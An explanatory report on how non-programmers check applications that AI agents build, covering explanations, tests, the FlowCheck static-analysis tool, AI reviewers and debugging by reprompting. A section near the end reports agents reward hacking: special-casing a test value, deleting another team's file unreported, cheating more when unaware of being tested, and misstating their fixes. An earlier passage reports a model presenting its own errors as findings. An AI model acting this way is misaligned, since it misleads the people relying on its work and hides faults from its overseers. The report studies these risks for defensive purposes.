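If they are right, extra information helps when it makes readers question an answer and hurts when it gives them something they cannot evaluate. For the illustrative expense application, an alternative could be "the limit could apply to each receipt instead of the whole claim", which a finance analyst can judge. Virk and Liu recommend more accessible alternatives but did not test any like this one.

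The samples are too small to establish whether the alternatives make a difference. If they made none, a gap as wide as eight against four out of nine would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The language model also wrote new answers for the second survey, so the rise from five of ten to eight of nine may partly reflect different wording. Separate steps substantially improved detection only for this one flaw, but requesting them takes the author no extra effort, so it is worthwhile even on weak evidence.

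### From data analyses to whole applications

An analyst might be better at finding errors in an expense application than these participants were with sales forecasts. The analyst works with the rules for expense claims, while few marketing managers have reason to know how a prediction model works. Virk and Liu note that people might find more errors in their usual work. But an application has screens, tables and access rules as well as calculations, so its explanation is either long or incomplete.

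The results are probably too optimistic because the explanations were corrected. At work, a business user receives the language model's explanation uncorrected, and it may misdescribe the code. Current language models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than Llama 3.1, so there are fewer errors to find. But this does not make readers better at finding them, and the remaining errors could be harder to see.

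### What studies from 2026 found

The closest follow-up is *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). Its 20 participants worked at a large technology company, five each in design, product management, software engineering and data science. Without help from AI, they reviewed a data analysis plan and a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The researchers had planted eight faults across the two.

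When the text stated the faulty choice openly, between 5 and 14 of the 20 participants noticed it. For example, 14 noticed that a study of how widely employees had adopted a tool left out everyone who had not used it. This is better than Virk and Liu's result, although half of the 20 participants were engineers or data scientists.

The other three faults could be found only by comparing the text with the code or the results. Three people noticed a chart whose scale made tiny differences look large. Nobody noticed that the commentary described a data-cleaning step the code did not perform, or that the write-up left out the main result, that the analysis had found practically no relationship. The engineers and data scientists missed both even though they had the code in front of them. Participants had only 30 minutes for the plan and the notebook together, so some may have run out of time.

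The same people also used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. The agent usually invented this information from values in certain columns, such as long working hours, and then trained the model to predict it from the same columns. A model built this way appears highly accurate but provides no information about real departures. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had one with this fault, and none of the 11 noticed. Two participants had agents check the work, but both of their completed notebooks still contained the fault. Participants who had expressed more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

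Programmers have trouble with explanations too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short generated statements, written in code, of what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct statements as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. Those who accepted an incorrect statement spent an average of 97 seconds on it, compared with 123 seconds for those who rejected it.

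Adding a plain-language comment to the statement did not improve programmers' judgement overall. When the comment left out one of the statement's conditions, programmers judged less accurately than with a complete comment, and they were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The statements came from much older language models, but the finding about confidence is worrying for an application's author, because a short summary of a long program has to leave things out.

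Clearer wording may not be enough to help users find errors. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers found error messages rewritten by a language model more readable, but they did not reliably fix more faults or fix them faster. Participants in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) largely ignored the plain-language summaries that came with edits to their code.

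### Questions, predictions and data as aids

People seem more willing to answer questions than to correct a text. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent that asked questions and then proposed a plan. The users answered 88 of its 99 questions. Only ten users changed the first plan in any way, and only two edited it directly, although 14 praised the option to do so. The finished workbooks were similar to those they made with an agent that started work immediately.

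The tasks in that study, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, had no correct answer, so it does not show how many errors people missed. But questions from the agent are well suited to finding the kind of fault that Virk and Liu's participants missed most. If the agent asks, "May an employee change the amount after approval?", the analyst in the illustrative expense example only has to know the company's policy. If the agent gives an explanation instead, the analyst first has to notice that it leaves out changes after approval.

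Thinking about the problem before reading the explanation also helps. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answer, whether or not it was right. People relied on the answer less blindly when they had to work on the problem before seeing it, but this took more effort. An analyst could do something similar by first writing down who must approve what, then opening the explanation.

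Non-programmers may also need to see data. The same paper describes a study of 22 professional analysts, who first checked what the AI had done and turned to the data once something looked wrong. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports that participants who were comfortable with code read it, while others preferred explanations or went back to the original data. Several of Virk and Liu's participants also asked for charts and concrete figures. In the illustrative expense application, the analyst would probably learn more from a list of ten sample claims and the approvals each received than from another paragraph of prose.

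### Undetected errors in spreadsheets

Non-programmers were making software with unnoticed errors long before language models. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed decades of research on spreadsheets. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, an average of 3.9% of cells contained an error. At this rate, a calculation that uses 100 cells has a 98% chance of containing at least one error. Auditors and other inspectors examined 85 spreadsheets in real use, often for days, and found errors in 94% of them. In nine experiments, more than 1,000 people searched for errors and found about 60% on average. Omissions were especially hard to detect. The people who built spreadsheets were nevertheless confident that theirs were accurate. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) calls errors like these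 "silent errors", because a wrong number in a cell looks like any other number.

Generated spreadsheets have not removed the problem. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) tried a tool based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a short exercise about the cost of building a wall, and its performance was sometimes excellent and sometimes poor. Newer models would do better, but their users would still have to decide what to do with a spreadsheet that somebody or something else made, which Grossman and colleagues call the "problem of confidence". *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) adds that generated formulas can be harder to inspect because the user never had to work them out.

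Additional readers help, but they evidently tend to overlook the same errors. In one of Panko's experiments, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. Three people who missed errors independently would have found about 95%. Two more finance analysts reading the explanation of the illustrative expense application might therefore overlook the same errors as the first.

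### What better models change

A simple formula shows how much depends on the reader and how much on the model:

**share of outputs with an undetected error = e(1 − d)**

Here, *e* is the share of outputs that contain an error, and *d* is the share of those errors that the author detects. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses the same relationship to calculate the accuracy of work that a person checks.

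In a hypothetical example, an older model makes an error in 20% of its outputs, and the author detects 30% of the errors. The share of outputs with an undetected error is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 140 in every 1,000. A newer model makes an error in 2% of its outputs, but the author has become less attentive and detects only 10% of the errors. The share is now 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 18 in every 1,000.

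The author now catches a much smaller share of the errors but still lets far fewer through. Even an author who stopped reading would let only 20 errors through with the newer model. To let only 18 through with the older model, the author would have to detect 91% of the errors, which even Panko's teams of three did not manage.

The drop in *d* is invented, but there are reasons to expect one. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed such a cell, the students missed 51% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share when the cells were more common. An analyst who has read forty accurate summaries also has little reason to read the next one closely. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that,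 if people's pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, keeping them checking becomes ever more expensive as the AI improves.

An application also contains many rules, and the author needs all the important ones to be right. Suppose the illustrative expense application has 30 rules, each with the invented chance of an undetected error given above, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one rule contains an undetected error is then about 99% with the older model and still about 42% with the newer one. The formula also treats all errors alike, so a misspelt button label counts as much as a fault that lets all users see each other's claims.

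Better models alone cannot reduce *e* to zero, because some errors come from details the author's description doesn't specify, such as whether the €1,000 limit includes tax.

Epping and colleagues also tested ways to keep people alert. Participants practiced on images with feedback, and they missed fewer cancerous cells when half of those images showed one, even though such cells remained rare in the main task. A company could try the same by giving its authors practice explanations that contain known faults. It is unknown whether a result about blood cells carries over to expense rules, but this would be easy to test.

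## Checking the application's behaviour through its screens

An author who doubts an explanation can check it by using the application. In the illustrative expense example, the analyst submits a claim for €80, switches to the manager's screen, presses "Approve" and watches the status change. This takes two minutes and no technical knowledge, and the analyst sees the same screens that colleagues will use. The analyst can find many faults this way, such as a button that does nothing or, after adding up the receipts, a wrong total.

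### What a trial run misses

A trial run follows one path through the program, so it doesn't reveal faults on other paths. Suppose again that a stray zero makes the expense application send only claims above €10,000 to finance, rather than those above €1,000. An analyst who tries a claim of €80 and another of €20,000 will see both go to the right place. Only a claim above €1,000 and no higher than €10,000 exposes the fault. If the code has "at least €1,000" where the policy has "above €1,000", only a claim for exactly €1,000 reveals the error.

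There are also too many cases to try. The grid of states and actions for this example has 25 cells, and checking each cell for three kinds of user makes 75 cases, before the analyst varies the amount, the currency or the number of receipts. Few people would work through all 75 once, let alone after every change.

An application can display a message such as "Claim saved" without saving anything. An analyst could discover this by closing and reopening the application to look for the claim, but might not think to do so after reading the message.

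*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent behavioural failure" for a fault in which the application runs and looks right but does not do what its user intended. In its main example, a customer of a shopping application types a valid promotional code and presses "Apply". The words "Discount applied!" appear, but the total stays the same.

### Where the expected result comes from

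A test consists of steps and an expected result. The test oracle is whatever determines what that result should be. When the analyst clicks through the expense application, the oracle is the analyst's knowledge of company policy. Software that runs hundreds of tests overnight needs the expected results in advance, and the difficulty of getting them is called the test oracle problem.

Someone who cannot program can still have a language model write the tests in seconds, but the model's easiest source for the expected results is the code itself, which may be wrong. Vir and colleagues point out this weakness in two existing tools. EvoSuite, from 2011, suggests expected results that match what the program currently does. TestPilot gives a language model a function's code and asks for tests, so the tests may repeat the code's mistakes.

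Here is how that could go in the expense example, with the limit wrongly set at €10,000:

| Manager approves a claim for | Expected result taken from the code | Expected result under company policy |
|---|---|---|
| €80 | Approved | Approved |
| €5,000 | Approved | Awaiting finance |
| €20,000 | Awaiting finance | Awaiting finance |

The program passes all three tests that the model took from the code, so the author sees three green ticks, although the second test checks for the wrong limit, €5,000. If an agent later corrects the limit to €1,000, that test will fail, and an agent told to keep every test passing might change the limit back.

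Tests of this kind record how the application behaves today. They can therefore reveal a regression, meaning a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work, but they cannot show that today's behaviour is right.

The author's description is a better source for the tests. If the model writes them from the sentence "Claims above €1,000 need a second approval from finance", the €5,000 test correctly expects a second approval, and the program fails it. The author can also check these tests, because a table of amounts and outcomes can be read without programming knowledge. However, the tests may not expose a misreading of the description. A model that took the €1,000 to exclude tax when it wrote the program may well do so again when it writes the tests.

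### Earlier tools for spreadsheet users

Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues addressed this problem for spreadsheet users in 1998 with a method called "What You See Is What You Test". The user ticks a cell if its value is right. The software works out which parts of the formulas that tick covers and colours the cells to show how much remains untested. This spares users from keeping track of what they have tested, which people do badly.

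In 2003, Burnett and other colleagues added assertions, which are statements about what a cell may contain, such as a number between 0 and 1,000. The software warns the user when a value breaks an assertion. An assertion stays in force when the numbers change, whereas a tick covers only the numbers on the screen at that moment. A year later, Amy Ko and Brad Myers described the Whyline, which let people ask why a program did or did not do something.

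A generated application is harder to check in these ways than a spreadsheet, where the values are in view and each formula sits behind its own cell. The expense application's records are out of sight, and its rules take effect only when somebody presses a button. An author therefore has to state expectations about actions, such as "if I press this, that should happen." Vir and colleagues point to earlier research showing that non-programmers can manage if-then rules like these, such as those for controlling a smart home.

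### Twenty-three failures in twelve applications

Before designing their tool, Vir and colleagues looked at what goes wrong by asking Claude Opus 4.7, the open language model DeepSeek V3, and Lovable to build the same four applications. These were a schedule for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery.

Each application went through four rounds with fixed prompts: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation and a changed feature. The researchers saved the code after every round and checked it by hand against expectations they had written down beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system, and sorted them into five categories. The right-hand column below gives an invented equivalent for the expense application.

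| Category | Example from the study | What it could look like for expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level correctness: the display does not match the data behind it | Clicking a small picture in the gallery opened a different picture | The manager clicks one claim and sees another's receipts |
| Dropped constraints: a later change removes an earlier rule | Tasks could go straight from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier prompt had forbidden | Large claims go from Submitted to Approved without finance |
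| Missing implied functionality: the screen offers something that does not work | An archive area invited users to drop cards there, but dropping a card did nothing | "Drag receipts here" accepts a file and ignores it |
| Breaking changes: a new feature damages an old one | After the task board became a whiteboard, its cards no longer showed their status | A new layout leaves out the claim's status |
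| Incomplete persistence: the application does not save or restore data properly | The gallery saved favourites by position, so they pointed to other pictures after a reload | Comments reappear under the wrong claim |

An attentive user could notice any of these failures, since the researchers did, but the researchers went through a list of expectations after every round. An ordinary author would probably have tested the rule about unfinished tasks when it was new and had little reason to test it again after the board became a whiteboard.

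Choosing another builder would not have helped much with some of the faults. All three systems broke the task rule, opened the wrong pictures and mixed up the saved favourites. All three also dropped the schedule's limit of one slot per speaker after a later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot.

The count of 23 mistakes does not give a failure rate, because the researchers do not relate it to how many things the applications got right. Today's language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the categories are likely to remain relevant longer than the count. Vir and colleagues found similar faults in public transcripts of other people's vibe coding. In one transcript, an agent built screens for searching and for past activity without creating the database tables they needed.

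In eleven of the 23 failures, the code's link between a user's action and the visible or lasting effect it should have had was missing or wrong. FlowCheck looks for faults in these links.

### How FlowCheck works

FlowCheck uses static analysis, which means checking a program by examining its code without running it. Programmers have such tools already, but they have to say what to look for in programming terms. FlowCheck lets the user do this by pointing at the application:

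1. The software scans the code and gives a unique label to every button, box and other element that lacks one.
2. The user opens the application with FlowCheck's controls on top and completes a sentence of the form "When I take [action], these update: [component]" by clicking on the elements. Things that have no place on the screen, such as stored data and outside services, are in a list. The user can join several effects with AND, OR, XOR (one or the other but not both) and NOT.
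3. FlowCheck turns the sentence into a constraint, a formal statement of what must or must not happen.
4. It translates the constraint into searches for CodeQL, an established analysis tool that turns a program into a database of its parts, the order in which they can run and the movement of data between them.
5. The user sees whether the code passed or failed, and which of the searches failed.

A constraint has this form:

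**P(event | action) = 1** or **P(event | action) = 0**

The notation comes from probability and means "the probability of the event, given the action". FlowCheck uses only the values 1 and 0. A value of 1 means that the event must happen on every path through the code that the action triggers, and 0 means that it must not happen on any of them. A path is one possible course through the program's branches, such as the one taken when a box is empty.

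A stands for a user's action, w for writing a value and r for reading one. So P(w(cartCount) | A(addCharger)) = 1 means that whenever the user presses the button that adds a charger, the program must update the cart's item count.

The analysis covers every path through the application, including those nobody has taken yet, whereas a trial run covers only one. It also returns the same result each time for the same code and constraint, which a language model does not always do.

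### The promo code, worked through

In the faulty shop, a short piece of code behind the "Apply" button reads the promo box. If the box contains SAVE20, the code fetches the saved total, multiplies it by 0.8 and displays "Discount applied!". It never displays or saves the new total, so a customer with $50 of goods sees the message but still owes $50.

The user clicks on the button, the promo box and the total, and FlowCheck produces this constraint:

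**P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1**

In words, pressing "Apply" must always update the total, using what is in the promo box. FlowCheck makes three searches, all starting from the code behind the button:

- Does at least one path update the total?
- Does every path update it?
- Does the new value come from the promo box and nowhere else?

The faulty code updates only the message, so FlowCheck finds paths that never update the total and reports a failure. A second constraint, with "persist" as its event, would cover saving. FlowCheck would then check that the button's code stores the total and that the page reads it back when it loads.

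The example also shows how hard it is to state an expectation exactly. If an agent added the two missing steps, the repaired shop would probably still fail the check under Vir and colleagues' definitions. A customer who mistypes the code should keep the old total, so one correct path does not update it. The discounted total is also calculated from the old total, but the constraint allows only the promo box as a source. The user would have to add a condition ("if the code is SAVE20") and a second source. A programmer could work this out, but a non-programmer might conclude that the discount is still broken and ask the agent to repair something that works.

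### An expense rule in the same language

For the illustrative expense application, the author would want to check the second approval first. Using FlowCheck's grammar and made-up names for the elements, the rule becomes:

**P(w(financeQueue) | A(approveBtn) AND r(claimTotal) > 1000) = 1**

If the manager presses "Approve" and the total is above 1,000, the claim must appear in finance's queue. FlowCheck would start from the code behind the manager's button and look for a step that adds to the queue. Because the rule has a condition, that step must also be inside a branch that reads the claim's total. An application without the second approval would fail this check, and so would one that sent claims to finance based on department instead of amount.

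An application that wrongly set the limit at €10,000 would evidently pass. FlowCheck checks that the branch reads the total, but the search described in the paper does not check which number the code compares it with. Vir and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not what the calculation does with it. The application's author would find this fault sooner by submitting a claim for €5,000.

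Other rules for the same application fit the language more or less well, going by its published definition:

| Rule | What FlowCheck could check |
|---|---|
| Pressing "Submit" saves the claim | All of it, including whether the claim is still there after a reload |
| Nobody changes the amount of an approved claim | That saving a new amount depends on the claim's status, but not on which status |
| Finance approves only after the manager | Not as stated, because a constraint may name only one action; the author would have to rephrase it in terms of the claim's status |
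| Dollar amounts use the rate on the day of the expense | That the application calls a currency service and uses its answer, but not that the date or the result is right |
| The manager gets a reminder after five days | Not the delay, because timing shows only when the program runs |
| Nobody splits a €1,400 dinner into two claims | Nothing useful, because the rule compares separate claims |
| Employees see only their own claims | Nothing useful, because the language has no way to refer to different users |

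The last rule needs an access rule, and a check of the screens would miss a fault there anyway.

The author's four sentences left out the second rule entirely. FlowCheck could have warned about a claim that grows from €900 to €1,400 after approval, but only if the author had thought of that case and written a constraint for it.

Vir and colleagues also listed 34 kinds of expectation a user might have of a web application, drawing on their failures, earlier research and their own experience. Static analysis can fully check 21 of them and partly check another eight. Checking the remaining five requires a running program.

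### Thirty planted faults

To test FlowCheck, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, build four small applications modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, with roughly 300 to 900 lines of code each. They wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each application, then guided an agent to plant seven or eight subtle faults in a copy of it, breaking about half of the constraints. In the imitation of Airbnb, for example, the booking page updated the total cost for up to four guests but not for larger groups.

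FlowCheck flagged all 30 planted faults and raised no false alarms. The researchers also gave the faulty code to three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro, and asked each to find the faults, using three prompts of increasing detail. Claude with the most detailed prompt did best, finding 26 of the 30, and most of the other combinations did far worse.

The language models were good at finding faults within a few lines, such as a wrong number or a value saved from the wrong box. They were weaker where they had to follow every branch or connect two distant parts of the program. In the imitation of Amazon, applying a promo code reset a stored summary of the cart to zero, and the checkout later read that summary, a fault that shows only when the two pieces of code are read together.

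Sometimes a model identified the fault and then dismissed it. One model reported that a quantity limit of 99 applied to only one product, but judged its absence from the others "likely intentional". The more detailed prompts led the models to read more of the code, but also made them more likely to accept it as correct.

FlowCheck had an advantage in this comparison that isn't visible in the scores. The researchers made each of the 30 faults by breaking a precisely stated constraint that FlowCheck already had, while the language models had at most a list of features and some advice about where bugs tend to occur. The result shows that FlowCheck translates constraints reliably and searches the code correctly, but not how many faults an author would find with it, since the author would have to think of the constraints first.

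The three language models were also older, well behind the Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra of November 2026, and each model was run only once on each prompt. A current model would probably narrow or close the gap of four faults.

The results for the 23 natural failures are less encouraging, because only 11 of them (48%) could be fully expressed as constraints. An author who wrote a perfect constraint for each of those 11 would still miss more than half of the failures. An author who thought of only half of those constraints would catch five or six.

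It is not yet known whether non-programmers can write the constraints, because none has used FlowCheck in a study. Vir and colleagues plan one. They designed the clicking and the sentence template for non-programmers, and both look easier than learning a diagram notation. But the user still has to decide when something must "always" happen, and the promo code example shows that this can be tricky even in a simple case.

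FlowCheck also cannot fully check applications that use React or Vue, two popular toolkits for building web pages. These toolkits assemble the screen while the program runs, so the analysis finds few elements in the code to attach a constraint to. The researchers avoided the problem by asking for plain JavaScript throughout, but an author who has never heard of React would not know to do this. FlowCheck has similar trouble with dragging and dropping, because programs implement it in too many different ways.

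### Letting a language model write the constraints

An author could have a language model write the constraints. Vir and colleagues tried this on the imitation of Amazon, which had seven planted faults. They explained the constraint language to the same three models, gave them the application's code and a description of it, and asked for a full set of constraints for finding bugs.

Claude wrote 30 to 60 constraints per run, DeepSeek 50 to 86 and Gemini 15 to 20. Nearly all made sense as expectations, but many broke the rules of the constraint language or referred to elements that did not exist. Only 34 to 44% of Claude's were valid. Writing constraints still helped each model find more of the seven faults. Claude found six, up from five with its best ordinary prompt, while DeepSeek went from three to five and Gemini from three to four.

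These gains amount to one or two faults in a single application, and the researchers do not call them conclusive. The idea is attractive for an author because it divides the work sensibly. The model proposes sixty expectations, the author deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing, and static analysis checks the application against them. Reading sixty sentences is tedious, but each is a claim about the business ("pressing Reject must not change the amount") that a finance analyst can accept or refuse.

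However, the models had access to the code, and a constraint derived from faulty code may describe the fault as the intended behaviour, just as a test can. An author should therefore have the model write constraints from the requirements and use the code only to find the names of the buttons.

### Asking a language model to check the work

The easiest check is to ask a language model, "Are there any bugs?", which was the simplest prompt in the FlowCheck experiment. This takes no preparation and can find faults that no constraint covers. Claude and DeepSeek, for example, both reported real bugs outside FlowCheck's scope. A current model is better at finding bugs than an analyst reading an explanation, so the question is worth asking.

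But a reviewing model needs an oracle too. As with a generated diagram, it can flag a limit of €10,000 as wrong only if it has the expense policy, so the author should supply the policy along with the original requirements.

The agent that built the application is the most convenient reviewer but probably the worst, because language models tend to overrate their own work. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models are no less biased in this way and can be more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

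A model can also misinterpret evidence of its own mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

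A model from another vendor avoids a model's bias towards its own work. But it has no more information about the company's policy, and it may fill the gaps in a vague description with the same usual assumptions, so two favourable reviews are weaker evidence than they appear. Specific complaints are more useful, particularly if the author asks for each one as steps to try on the screen, such as submitting a claim for €1,200 as an employee, approving it as the manager, and then looking in finance's queue. The author can confirm or dismiss that complaint in a minute without reading any code.

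### Agents that cheat to pass a check

Once an agent has information about a task's checks, it may satisfy them while violating the task's intent, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as reward hacking. In the expense example, the analyst might report that the test with a €5,000 claim fails and ask the agent to make it pass. Correcting the limit would fix the error, but the test would also pass if the agent added a line that sends claims of exactly €5,000 to finance or changed the test's expected result.

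Agents vary widely in how often they do such things. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

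Gray Swan's percentages cover more than tampering with tests. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The percentages therefore do not measure how often an agent will fake a passing test in an expense application, but they show that the choice of model matters a great deal. As in Power Apps vibe, an administrator may make that choice instead of the author.

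Measured rates may also be too low for models that recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's descriptions of some of its solutions also gave different numbers from those in its code. The work took a few days and peralice calls it tentative, but these discrepancies are a reason not to accept an agent's account of how it fixed a fault.

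Having a second agent review the work does not reliably prevent cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models in which agents could see one another's submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had already caught and rejected a cheat. So rejecting a bad repair may not be enough if the agent can still see it when it tries again.

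Efroni warns that people and language models can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. An author who cannot read the code has one easy defence, which is to withhold some test cases from the agent. The analyst tells the agent that the €5,000 claim went wrong and, after the repair, tries €1,001, €3,700 and €9,999, which never appeared in the conversation. If the agent only added a line of code for exactly €5,000, the application will get all three wrong.

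## Debugging and changing an application by prompting

When a test claim ends up in the wrong place, an author who cannot edit the code has to ask the agent for a repair. The author describes the symptom in the chat, waits while the model changes the program, and tries again. Programmers who vibe code do much the same. In the 2025 post that gave the practice its name, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described pasting error messages into the chat without comment and added that "usually that fixes it". Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed more than eight hours of video of programmers working this way and saw the same cycle of prompting, quick checking and prompting again. Everyone in the videos had programming experience and could also edit the code by hand, so the study cannot show what happens to people who cannot.

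Failures that produce an error message are easier to fix by prompting because the message gives the model something specific to work on. When an application misbehaves without an error message, the author has to describe the symptom.

### A change that removes the second approval

Suppose the illustrative expense application works correctly, and its author asks for one more feature: "When a manager is on holiday, a deputy should be able to approve claims." The existing code behind the manager's "Approve" button compares the total with €1,000 and sends larger claims to finance. The agent replaces that code with a single approval step for managers and deputies, which records who approved the claim and sets its status to Approved but no longer compares the total with €1,000. Vir and colleagues classify this kind of regression as a dropped constraint.

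The author tests the new feature with a claim for €80. The deputy presses "Approve", the status changes, and the author publishes the new version. Two weeks later, a colleague in finance says that the queue has been empty for a while.

The author tells the agent, "Finance can't see new claims." This is true, but it describes a problem on finance's screen, and the fault is in the approval step. The agent finds that the screen lists only claims in the Awaiting finance state, so it adds approved claims above €1,000 to the list. Finance sees claims again, and the author considers the problem solved. But these claims are already approved, so the company can still pay them before anyone in finance has looked at them.

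| Test | Correct result | After the deputy feature | After the "repair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves €80 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Manager approves €1,200 | Awaiting finance | Approved | Approved, and visible to finance |
| Deputy approves €1,200 | Awaiting finance | Approved | Approved, and visible to finance |

A good current agent might well trace the empty queue to the approval step, but the author cannot easily tell whether it did, because finance's list fills up either way.

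A better report would be: "I submitted a claim for €1,200 and the manager approved it. Its status is now Approved, but it should be Awaiting finance. This worked before we added deputies." It gives the steps, the actual result, the expected result and when the application last worked. Writing it takes no technical knowledge. The author can also ask the agent to explain the cause before changing anything. If the agent attributes the problem to finance's screen, the author can reply that the status itself is wrong.

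After the repair, the author has to run all three tests again, not just the one that failed, because the agent may have restored the comparison for managers but not for deputies.

### Asking again instead of finding the cause

Reprompting means responding to a fault by asking the language model again instead of finding the cause. Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, using 20 videos about vibe coding. Seven of the videos were live sessions, with 254 prompts in total. The title comes from how people described debugging, as trying again and hoping for a better result because the outcome of each request is unpredictable.

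Only two of the seven live sessions showed people who were not professional programmers. According to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which summarises the study, non-professionals struggled to debug, and one of them pasted in 31 error messages in a row. One person's session does not show how common such long runs are, but it does show how little pasting in errors requires of the user. Error messages may help the model locate a crash, but even 31 of them add no information about what the user wanted.

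Repeated attempts are also risky because each one changes the program. If every attempt has the same chance *r* of breaking something the author does not notice, then after *n* attempts:

**chance of at least one unnoticed regression = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

With a made-up *r* of 5%, the chance is about 23% after five attempts and about 80% after 31. The visible fault may well be gone by then, so the author is less likely to look for others.

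The people in the videos limited this risk by undoing changes, keeping old versions, asking for small changes, and using automated tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious code). An author who does not program can do at least the first three. After two or three failed repairs, it is probably better to go back to the version before the first attempt and describe the fault again than to keep changing the repaired version.

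But if the model usually finds the fault from a pasted error message, reprompting with that message is the quickest method, even for programmers. Agents can now also go through much of the loop without the user. In November, Replit (2026) launched Missions, where a group of agents plans, builds, tests and improves software within a budget and limits that the user sets. In the company's example, agents spent two days and up to $3,000 building a tool for monitoring applications, and tested it against measurable goals for performance and reliability.

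An author who uses such a product will see far fewer crashes. The agents can also test the second approval, but only if the goals include it. Missions asks questions during set-up to define success, which should help with rules that the author forgot to mention. If the questions don't bring up the approval rule, the agents can make a hundred repairs without detecting that finance's approval is gone.

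### What 162 users reported

The largest comparison of programmers and non-programmers began with *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), a review of 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and similar online sources. Many accounts described quick success, but most people who judged the code considered it flawed. People often skipped testing or left it to the AI. The researchers warn of a new group of "vulnerable" developers who can build a product but cannot debug it.

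The review cannot show how common this is, because it looked for accounts of behaviour such as accepting code with little or no testing and excluded experienced developers who had checked their work carefully. It was more useful as a source of questions for the survey that followed.

For that survey, reported in *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) recruited people through Prolific, an online panel. They analysed responses from 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median rating in each group.

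| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code sometimes looks right but behaves wrongly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The code is often fragile or has errors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I cannot understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

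The groups did not differ significantly on the first three statements. Non-developers were evidently as aware as professionals that generated code can be wrong, but they reprompted more than professionals and gave up more often than both other groups. Neither difference is large, as group membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers about reprompting and about 7% in those about giving up.

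Respondents also reported how often they check generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals answered "always", and about 45% of novices answered "often". Non-developers were spread more evenly over the less frequent answers, and theirs was the only group in which anyone answered "never". But respondents may have meant different things by "checking". A professional might read the code, while a non-developer might click through the screens.

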